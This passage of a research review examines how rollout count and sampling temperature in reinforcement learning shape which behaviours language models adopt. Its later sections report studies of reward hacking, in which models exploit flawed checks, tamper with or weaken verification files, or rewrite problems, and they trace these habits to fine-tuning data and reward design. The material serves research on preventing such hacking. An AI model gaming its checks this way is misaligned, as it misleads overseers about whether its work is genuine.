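but never below 0.8 or above 1.2. Low entropy therefore triggers hotter sampling and high entropy triggers colder sampling. Compared with GRPO, the method raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by 2.0 to 3.2 points across three models. In a test with 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model also solved more problems than either the GRPO model or the base model.

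Performance peaked at an intermediate entropy target. Two cruder ways of raising entropy did worse than plain GRPO, which averaged 51.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding a strong entropy bonus to the objective gave 47.2%, and greatly loosening the limit on how fast tokens could gain probability gave 46.7%.

Developers can also remove the mismatch by computing the update's probabilities at the sampling temperature. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, compared this with updating at a fixed temperature while the sampling temperature varied from token to token. Matching the temperatures gave better results and steadier training, especially early on, when gradients were large.

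The alternative is importance sampling, which keeps the mismatch but reweights each sample by the ratio of the model's probability to the sampler's. A token with a 10% probability appears in only 1.2% of draws at T = 0.5, so each appearance gets a weight of about eight. A few such tokens can dominate an update. Truncated importance sampling caps the weights, which makes training steadier but leaves some of the bias.

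### Fixed, mixed and scheduled temperatures

Direct comparisons of training temperatures have mostly used small models and produced small differences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Rollouts*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and 16 rollouts per prompt at three temperatures. They evaluated each model with the same samplers, greedy decoding for pass@1 and T = 0.6 for pass@8, and averaged over eight benchmarks:

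| Training T | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.2 | 47.1% | 60.5% |
| 1.4, without the entropy bonus | 48.8% | 60.9% |

With the standard entropy bonus, runs at T = 1.4 became unstable and frequently collapsed. The researchers made them usable by setting the bonus to zero, so the last row differs from the others in both temperature and entropy bonus. At 1.4, pass@8 fell only for their new method, EDEN, and rose slightly for GRPO, from 59.4% to 60.9%. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that extreme temperatures often reduce pass@8. The GRPO rise could be partly chance, because pass@8 varied with a standard deviation of 0.9 points when they repeated GRPO training on a smaller model with three random seeds.

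Zhuang and colleagues also found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at a single temperature worked only up to about 1.4. When they sampled each prompt at a mixture of temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4, the model matched the best single temperature early on and later beat it. This is useful because the best setting early in a run may not remain the best. Even a mixture of 1.0 with four temperatures around 2 matched the best single temperature, at about 56% accuracy on MATH problems. With four temperatures around 3, accuracy was still 51%. Text sampled at T = 3 is mostly noise, so nearly all the useful training signal must have come from the rollouts at 1.0. The mixture protects against a bad choice of temperature, but this test doesn't show that the hottest samples helped exploration.

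Another variant applies heat only where the model is undecided. It compares the entropy of each token's distribution with that of recent tokens, and uses a high temperature when the entropy is among the highest and a low one otherwise. On two AIME competitions with 30 problems each, the results were:

| Training temperature | 2024, average accuracy | 2024, pass@256 | 2025, average accuracy | 2025, pass@256 |
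|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 18.0% | 54.8% | 9.9% | 51.7% |
| 1.2 | 17.5% | 57.4% | 10.6% | 53.3% |
| Varied by token | 23.5% | 55.4% | 11.5% | 40.5% |

Raising the single temperature to 1.2 increased pass@256 by less than one problem in each year's set. Varying the temperature by token gave the best average accuracy but lowered pass@256 by more than three problems on the 2025 set. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this loss to stronger exploration, which they say spread probability over more solution paths. This explanation is hard to accept because a wider spread should have helped most at 256 attempts. In another experiment, on a DeepSeek model of the same size, varying the temperature by token worked well for 100 steps, but performance on test problems then fell sharply while the training reward looked normal.

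They also tested schedules that raise the temperature during training. Adding 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a steady increase, but adding 0.05 every 25 steps reduced accuracy, even though the average rate is the same. They attribute this to the model needing time to make use of one increase before the next. When they applied the increases only to high-entropy tokens, the larger jumps gave the best pass@1 and the steady increase gave the best pass@32. All the experiments used 1.5-billion-parameter models, so the schedules may not transfer to larger ones.

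The temperature can also change within a single answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, start hot and cool as the answer proceeds, on the theory that early tokens set the direction and later ones fill in details. They support this with an experiment in which a model branched into several continuations at different points. Early branches gave better majority-vote answers than late ones. For token t, the temperature is

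Tₜ = max(1 + T_max − exp(t/d), T_min)

where d controls how slowly the answer cools. With T_max = 1.2, it starts at 1.2 and falls to 1.0 after about 0.18d tokens. The default d begins at 25 and grows by 5 with every training step. The temperature therefore drops below 1 after about 5 tokens at the start of training, after 96 tokens at step 100, and after 916 tokens at step 1,000. By then many short answers would be hot from beginning to end, so the method also raises the average temperature over the run. Its results can't be credited to cooling within the answer alone.

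Yang and colleagues compared their method with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their method had a higher pass@16 during training, and entropy didn't simply fall from the start as it usually does. On a stricter measure, the worst of 16 answers, the method kept its lead only with truncated importance sampling. The temperature fell as low as 0.1 for the smaller models, but the 7-billion-parameter model needed a floor of 0.8 because colder sampling led it to plausible but wrong solutions.

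### Does heat produce different approaches?

A different approach may depend on one choice that the model hardly ever makes, as in the earlier example of a rare opening. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found an extreme case in the first token of an answer. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most likely first token an average probability of 65%, and its twentieth most likely about one in 77,000. When forced to begin with the twentieth, the model still solved 85.4% of the problems, compared with 87.7% for the most likely token.

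At T = 2.0, the twentieth choice of first token would still appear in only 1.4% of groups of eight, and the model would sample every later token at far too high a temperature. Kim and No's method, REFT, therefore chooses the first token directly. It picks several of the most probable first tokens at random, with equal chances, and divides the group's rollouts evenly among them. The model samples the rest of each answer as usual. The continuations varied more in meaning than those from ordinary sampling, even when the comparison excluded the first token.

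REFT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% under GRPO to 43.8%, and its average pass@8 from 55.4% to 59.7%. Three of those benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so each problem is worth about three points. On the fourth, a set of 500 MATH problems, the gains were 1.6 points in pass@1 and 0.8 points in pass@8. The direction of the effect was consistent across models, but the averages probably exaggerate its size.

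REFT changes the opening tokens, while Yang and colleagues keep the temperature at 1.0 there to protect standard phrases. Whether changing them helps may depend on the model's earlier training. In Kim and No's comparison of two versions of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the instruction-tuned model solved about as many problems from unlikely openings as from likely ones, but the base model did worse from unlikely openings. An answer that starts with "Convert" instead of "First" may still use the same method. EDEN also acts before the first token, adding a random disturbance to the input for 4 of 16 rollouts. At T = 1, its pass@8 was 62.1%, higher than GRPO's at any of the three temperatures.

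Gurung and colleagues tested the difference between raising the temperature and finding new approaches most directly, by comparing high-temperature samples with the planned approaches described earlier. The planned approaches come from either a plain list, called Verbalized Sampling, in which the model also estimates a probability for each approach, or a decision tree, called GROOT. The researchers put each approach into a separate prompt as a hidden instruction, and the model writes a solution as if the idea were its own. They discard solutions that mention the instruction and train on the rest with the original question, so the trained model needs no special prompt.

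On 1,833 training problems that the model rarely solved, four independent samples per problem solved 42 at the default temperature and 60 at T = 1.5, while four GROOT samples solved 155. Independent sampling solved 379 with 64 samples per problem at T = 1.5. From this, the researchers estimate that independent sampling needs about 26 samples to match GROOT's four. The true number is probably lower because the estimate ignores diminishing returns.

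The next table shows how models trained on these samples performed on similarly hard problems. The first two columns are averages over two benchmarks outside the training data, and the last is for test problems from the same source as the training data:

| Training data | Pass@1, outside | Pass@64, outside | Pass@64, same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 5.2% | 21.9% |
| 4 independent samples | 0.2% | 5.2% | 19.8% |
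| 4 independent, T = 1.5 | 0.3% | 8.0% | 22.4% |
| 64 independent | 0.2% | 6.5% | 21.5% |
| 64 independent, T = 1.5 | 0.3% | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 4 from GROOT | 1.4% | 15.5% | 30.5% |
| 4 from Verbalized Sampling | 1.8% | 17.5% | 30.2% |
| 4 from GROOT, wrong only | 1.1% | 12.8% | 26.4% |
| 4 from Verbalized Sampling, wrong only | 1.1% | 14.8% | 29.1% |

Raising the sampling temperature helped on problems from outside the training source, where four high-temperature samples gave better training data than 64 at the default temperature. Increasing the number of high-temperature samples from four to 64 added nothing. Listing approaches, as GROOT does, helped far more. The 64 high-temperature samples solved more than twice as many training problems as GROOT but still produced a weaker model, so the number of solved problems can't explain GROOT's advantage.

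The results from wrong programs need more caution, because some of their benefit may come from quantity. Four samples for each of 1,833 problems make 7,332 programs, and at most 620 of GROOT's can be correct, since it solved only 155 problems. The wrong-only training sets were therefore probably many times larger than the correct-only ones. A second task, planning the next passage of a story, gives a cleaner comparison because the training sets were kept equal in size. A plan scored well if it made the real passage easier to predict. With eight plans per passage, the model trained on GROOT's worst plans produced a plan that passed the 10% improvement mark for 7.5% of passages, compared with 6.8% after training on good independent plans and 10.6% after training on good GROOT plans. Variety still helped at equal size, but by less than the programming results suggest.

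Raising the sampling temperature helped much more with story plans than with programs. Sixteen plans sampled at T = 1.5 passed a low threshold of 5% improvement on 5,326 of 6,295 passages, compared with 1,921 at the default temperature and 2,775 for GROOT without a raised temperature. Even so, models trained on the independent high-temperature plans did worse at every threshold than those trained on listed approaches. Raising the temperature also improved GROOT and Verbalized Sampling, so developers can combine a higher temperature with either method.

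In the programming task, Gurung and colleagues' small model scored higher after training on its own varied samples than on independent samples from a much larger teacher. With a longer answer limit for every model, its pass@64 on the outside benchmarks was 13.4% after training on samples from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 20.1% after training on its own samples generated with GROOT and 22.8% with Verbalized Sampling.

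The researchers then used the trained models as starting points for reinforcement learning. On the outside benchmarks, with the usual answer limit, pass@64 rose from 15.5% to 18.0% for the GROOT model but fell from 17.5% to 16.0% for the Verbalized Sampling model. The untrained model reached 11.4%, and the one trained on four independent samples reached 10.9%. In a repeat of the experiment with Nemotron 3 Nano, another 4-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning brought every starting point to about the same performance, though the models trained on varied approaches reached it sooner.

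## Do these settings decide which behaviours a model ends up with?

A model can usually earn the same reward in several ways. For example, it may write a program or reason in prose, and it may do the task or exploit a flaw in the check. Training often makes one of these behaviours dominant. The candidate count can affect whether a rare behaviour becomes dominant and how soon. But researchers have also changed which behaviour dominates without changing N or T, by altering the reward, the earlier training data or the order of the prompts.

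### Baseline rate, reward and sampling

Evolutionary game theory has a simple equation for competition of this kind. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) sets it out for a population whose members copy one another's successes. The share πₐ of behaviour a changes at the rate

dπₐ/dt = πₐ (qₐ − v)

where qₐ is the behaviour's average reward and v is the average over the whole population. This is the replicator equation. A behaviour spreads while it earns more than the average, and v rises as better-paid behaviours spread. After time t, each share is proportional to its starting value times exp(qₐt), the same weighting as in the ideal selection loop with unlimited candidates.

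Suppose a model has three ways of handling programming tasks. Its usual method passes the tests 50% of the time, a more careful method passes 80% of the time, and a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the tests always passes. The shares then develop as follows:

| Time | Usual method | Careful method | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 64.9% | 30.7% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 25.4% | 53.7% | 20.9% |
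| 15 | 4.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 25.7% | 73.7% |

The shortcut overtakes the careful method at t = ln(9.5/0.5)/(1 − 0.8) ≈ 14.7. If its baseline rate were 0.05% instead of 0.5%, it would overtake at t ≈ 26.2. If its baseline rate stayed at 0.5% but it passed only 90% of the time, it would overtake at t ≈ 29.4. Halving the shortcut's reward advantage therefore delays it more than cutting its baseline rate tenfold.

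The equation uses exact average rewards, so neither N nor T appears in it. A real run has to estimate those averages from samples. A behaviour with a rate of 0.05% first appears after 16 updates on average with 128 samples per update, and after 2.5 updates with 1,024. Until it appears, training may make it even rarer by reinforcing other behaviours. Temperature changes the rate itself. If the shortcut depends on one choice between two tokens and has a probability of 0.5% at T = 1, the sampler picks it 0.05% of the time at T = 0.7 and 1.2% of the time at T = 1.2.

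The equation helps separate these causes, but it doesn't predict how many updates a real run will take. In a language model, a reward on one prompt also changes behaviour on others, and a behaviour's average reward can rise as the model gets better at it.

### Which existing habit wins

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models from scratch, so they knew which behaviours each one could have learned. The pretraining text included up to three sets of solved mathematics problems, each with its own format: a Python function, code between special tags, or ordinary prose. They then trained the models on GSM8K with PPO, drawing eight candidates per question at T = 0.7. One format became dominant, often within the first pass through the questions, and the others almost disappeared.

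The winner was not always the commonest format or the most accurate one. In the table, "×4" and "×8" show how many times the pretraining text repeated the tagged-code dataset:

| Model size | Formats in pretraining | Winner | Commonest at the start | Most accurate at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | Function, tagged code ×4 | Function | Tagged code | Function |
| 150 million | Function, tagged code ×8 | Tagged code | Tagged code | Function |
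| 1 billion | All three | Prose | Not prose, which was the rarest | Function |

The first two models started with similar mixtures of formats, but the one that settled on tagged code ended up less accurate. If each format kept a fixed accuracy, the most accurate one would always win under the replicator equation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose, so prose could overtake the format that was ahead at the start. They describe the tagged-code result as a failure of reinforcement learning and don't explain it.

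The training method also affected how completely one format took over. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, PPO kept some prose answers alongside the dominant format, and pass@64 stayed stable instead of declining slightly. GRPO with the same penalty still converged on one format. Expert iteration, with 64 candidates per question, changed the mix of formats only slightly. The researchers attribute this to restarting from the base model in every round, but the candidate count also differed.

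A model can learn to use different behaviours on different prompts. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order, which suits puzzles where the result is unknown. Backward reasoning starts from the result and undoes the steps, which suits puzzles where the starting number is unknown. After fine-tuning, the model chose between the two methods at random. Within about 40 GRPO updates, with eight rollouts at T = 0.7, it learned to match the method to the puzzle. Accuracy on longer puzzles rose to at least 95%, while models with only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60% and those with only backward reasoning at about 50%.

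The mixture of questions then determined how common each method was. When 75% or 90% of the training questions suited forward reasoning, the model used it in about the same share of its answers. The model had learned when to use forward reasoning, but someone who only counted methods over all its outputs would see what looked like a general preference for it.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also compared group sizes. At their usual learning rate, the final reward was 97% with groups of 8 and 98% with groups of 16. At five times that rate and with a stronger KL penalty, it was 96% with groups of 8 but 52% with groups of 16. They report the rewards for this comparison but not which methods the model used, so the low score could mean that the model failed to choose between methods or that training became unstable.

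The tool game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gives clearer evidence on group size. When the training games often showed the switch from key to hammer, reinforcement learning moved the model towards the better choice. After one failure, when the key was still better, the probability of switching fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, when the hammer was better, it rose from 56% to 77%. Both probabilities moved in these directions in all six combinations of training objective and group size. Group size affected the outcome only when the switch was rare, as in the fixed-budget runs described earlier.

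A model may also need to have some reasoning habits already before training can strengthen them. Qu reports that Gandhi and colleagues in 2025 linked successful self-improvement to four habits: checking one's work, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these habits improved less under the same training, but improved much more after further pretraining on text rich in the habits. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore respond very differently to the same N and T.

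### How a rare habit takes over

A habit can start out very rare and still become dominant if it has little competition. The AI company Prime Intellect tested this by secretly rewarding a chosen word. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The last column applies the replicator equation, with its speed set to match the result for "forgotten":

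| Rewarded word | Baseline rate | Updates until half of outputs had it | Replicator estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 | 29 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of outputs when its run ended at update 100. The equation fits the two more common words but greatly underestimates the wait for the rarer ones. Each update used 128 outputs, so at its baseline rate "forgotten" would appear ten times per update and "Tuesday" only once in five updates. Many early updates therefore had no examples of "Tuesday" to reinforce. The word also fitted the topic badly. As it spread, the rates of nine other words Prime Intellect tracked shifted by more than five percentage points, mostly upwards, apparently because the model was writing a different kind of story.

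Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity makes a habit safe from amplification. The evidence for this is thin for the rarest words, because the table gives only one result for each word. All the baseline rates are multiples of 1/640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared only once in 640 outputs. If so, its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

A rare behaviour can also become rarer, as using the hammer did in the tool game. The alternative was the key, which usually worked, whereas "Tuesday" had few strong alternatives in an open-ended story.

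In further experiments, Prime Intellect measured the effect of competition directly. The model wrote short texts under up to nine explicit rules, such as avoiding commas, and also earned a hidden reward for using the word "silver". The prompts and the hidden reward stayed the same, but the scoring of the explicit rules changed:

| Score for the explicit rules | How it behaved | Updates until half of outputs had "silver" |
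|---|---|---|
| All rules or nothing | Stuck near zero | 38 |
| Easiest rule only | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all nine | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the model had nothing left to gain from the rules, or no realistic way to gain more. GRPO's formula can produce this effect. Suppose the hidden reward makes up 10% of the total and one of eight rollouts contains the word. If all eight score the same on the rules, those scores cancel out, and the rollout with the word gets an advantage of +2.65, however small the hidden reward's weight is. If the scores on the rules vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the word adds only about 0.48 to the advantage.

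Prime Intellect also banned the letter "v", which should have discouraged the hidden word "silver", but the word spread more readily. The ban made a high score on the rules harder to reach, so the hidden reward became the easier way to improve. None of these experiments varied the group size or the temperature, and the account gives no value for either.

### Do more rollouts bring reward hacking on sooner?

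Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the intended task. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tested how the number of rollouts affects its onset in *SimHack*. They collected 325 GRPO runs with 33 training recipes, in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. The checks on their solutions had known, exploitable weaknesses. They defined the onset as the first update in which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

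Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to as many as 64 could make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training then reinforces. In the tool game, larger groups made a rare behaviour less likely to take over, but the total number of attempts there was fixed. In the hacking runs, the total grew with group size, from 256 rollouts per update (16 prompts with 16 rollouts each) to 1,024 with 64 rollouts per prompt.

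The next table gives the expected number of groups per update that contain at least one hack, for two baseline rates:

| Rollouts per prompt | Prompts | Total rollouts | Hack rate 0.1% | Hack rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 0.25 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.99 | 15.4 |
| 64 | 4 | 256 | 0.25 | 3.8 |

Larger groups bring more chances to reinforce the hack when the number of prompts is fixed at 16. If the total number of rollouts is fixed instead, they bring no more chances when the hack is rare and far fewer when it is common. The two findings are therefore consistent, and the earlier onset is as much evidence about extra sampling as about group size. Deng and colleagues also measured the onset in updates, and an update with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many rollouts as one with 16. If hacking took over after half as many updates, the model would still have produced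 twice as many rollouts.

Other parts of the recipe also had large effects. A model with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes reached the onset later than one with a lower rate. The learning rate mattered too. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵, the simulator and a forecast from real runs both had a prediction error of exactly zero. The researchers recorded the final update as the onset whenever a run never reached the threshold, so the zero error probably means that hacking never became dominant at the lower learning rate.

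Changing only the order of the prompts changed when hacking began. It started sooner when the easy problems came first than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come later, when few honest solutions are available to compete with the hacks. They designed four orders to delay hacking, choosing them with the help of simulations. These orders postponed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler orders, and the rate of honest solutions before the onset was slightly higher.

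Their simulator, SimHack, resembles the replicator equation but adds transfer between prompts. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and updates them as

new state ∝ α × old state + β

The factor α strengthens or weakens behaviours that the model already shows on the prompt. The term β adds the effect of rewards on other prompts, so a hack can spread to a prompt where it was almost absent. Both depend on which rollouts the model happens to produce. The full version applies the update to logits instead of probabilities.

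The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict eight recipes for the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for a forecast based on five real runs of the same recipe. Runs with identical settings can therefore differ so much that five of them predict the others poorly, so comparing two values of N with one run each would show little.

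### How earlier training shapes the hack

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used Countdown, the number puzzle from the pass@k experiments, to test where hacking comes from. Models could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files used to check it. Every GRPO run used eight rollouts per puzzle. Of eight models trained directly, only two learned to hack.

Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the flawed check, and about 1.2% were hacks. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its answers under greedy decoding. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning. The group size and the reward had not changed,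 so this is strong evidence that the hacks in the fine-tuning data caused the later hacking.

Models also started hacking sooner when the data contained more hacks. Khalifa and colleagues fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time whichever percentage was used, and only the speed at which it got there changed. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with 5% hacks, and at about 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%. Some models hardly hacked at all, including Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on the data with 1.2% hacks.

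The two models also hacked in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the examples, almost always weakened the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the problem into one it could solve. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a particular method as well as a tendency to cheat. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

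### OpenAI's goblins

A harmless habit in OpenAI's models shows how the effects of a small reward can spread through several generations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The source was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

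The reward for the Nerdy style favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without them. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. As mentions rose in samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, although OpenAI applied the reward only to samples with the prompt.

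Reused outputs could then carry the habit into later models. OpenAI had trained models on outputs from earlier reinforcement learning, and it found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. In terms of the replicator equation, a habit that gained share in one model started at a higher baseline rate in the next. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data only after GPT-5.5 had started training.

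The evidence for transfer between prompts is fairly direct, because OpenAI tracked both kinds of sample during training. The evidence for the feedback loop through reused data is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't compare GPT-5.5 with a version trained on filtered data. OpenAI also doesn't report the number of rollouts or the sampling temperature, so the case doesn't show how either setting affected the loop.

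### Do reward, data and prompt order matter more?

These results support the objection that N and T are minor causes of a model's behaviour. Removing a few hacks from the fine-tuning data cut one model's hacking rate from 96% to nearly zero, and changing the scoring rule for the same task doubled the time a hidden word took to spread. No change in N has had a comparable effect on hacking.

The arithmetic also supports the objection. While a behaviour is rare, its expected number of appearances is the number of samples times its rate, so four times as many samples make up for a rate four times lower. Most of the runs in this section used between 8 and 64 rollouts per prompt, an eightfold range, but the baseline rates of two of Prime Intellect's words, "Tuesday" and "forgotten", differed by a factor of 50. Differences in earlier training can therefore easily outweigh any realistic change in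 N.

More sampling also can't make up for a poor selection method. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) on a task where the researchers could classify every step a model took. RFT explored enough to produce plenty of new kinds of step, but it trained on whole successful answers, including any useless or invalid steps in them.

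GRPO can learn from the failures too. Suppose n of N rollouts succeed, and a certain step appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. The advantages of all the rollouts that contain the step add up to

√(n(N − n)) × [k₊/n − k₋/(N − n)]

A step's total advantage under GRPO is positive only if the step is more common among successes than among failures. If four of eight rollouts succeed, and the step appears in two of the successes and three of the failures, the total is 4 × (0.50 − 0.75), or −1. GRPO therefore discourages the step, while RFT trains the model to reproduce it in two of the four training examples.

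N can decide the outcome when a run is close to discovering a behaviour, but it has little influence when the behaviour is common or practically absent. In the tool game, at a fixed budget, the group size alone determined whether nearly all runs or almost none learned the switch. The objection therefore goes too far if it means that N never matters.

Many of the experiments that seem to favour other causes kept N and T fixed, so they show that data and rewards matter, but not that the settings matter less. Prompt order also acts partly through sampling, because it determines which behaviours the model can produce while training is still changing it.

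### The missing test of training temperature

Temperature could have a larger effect on rare behaviours than N does. In the example at the start of this section, raising it from 0.7 to 1.2 made the shortcut 23 times as likely in each sample. But no experiment found so far varies a language model's training temperature and measures which behaviour takes over, such as an answer format or a reward hack.

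The two closest experiments measure performance and don't track which methods or habits became more common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 when training an 8-billion-parameter model on programming. The lower temperatures kept entropy steadier but gave worse results, while high ones could make entropy grow out of control. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) tests temperature both early and late in a long training run. Early on, a temperature of 1.2 made training more stable, and accuracy on AIME 2024 followed the same pattern as the reward.

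*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tracks competing behaviours, but only in a simulation with a handful of possible actions. It follows each action's probability at temperatures of 1, 2, 5 and 20, and separately with 2 to 10 rollouts. More rollouts made learning steadier without changing its general course. Each action has a fixed reward and a single probability, so the simulation leaves out the long sequences of tokens in which a high temperature causes mistakes.

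The sampler in the hacking experiments may have limited which hacks could appear. Deng and colleagues drew every rollout at T = 0.7 with a top-p threshold of 0.95. If the software applied the temperature first, then in a choice between two tokens, these settings excluded the less likely one whenever the model gave it a probability below about 11%. A hack that depended on such a token could not appear in their runs, whatever the value of N, but it could appear at T = 1 without truncation.
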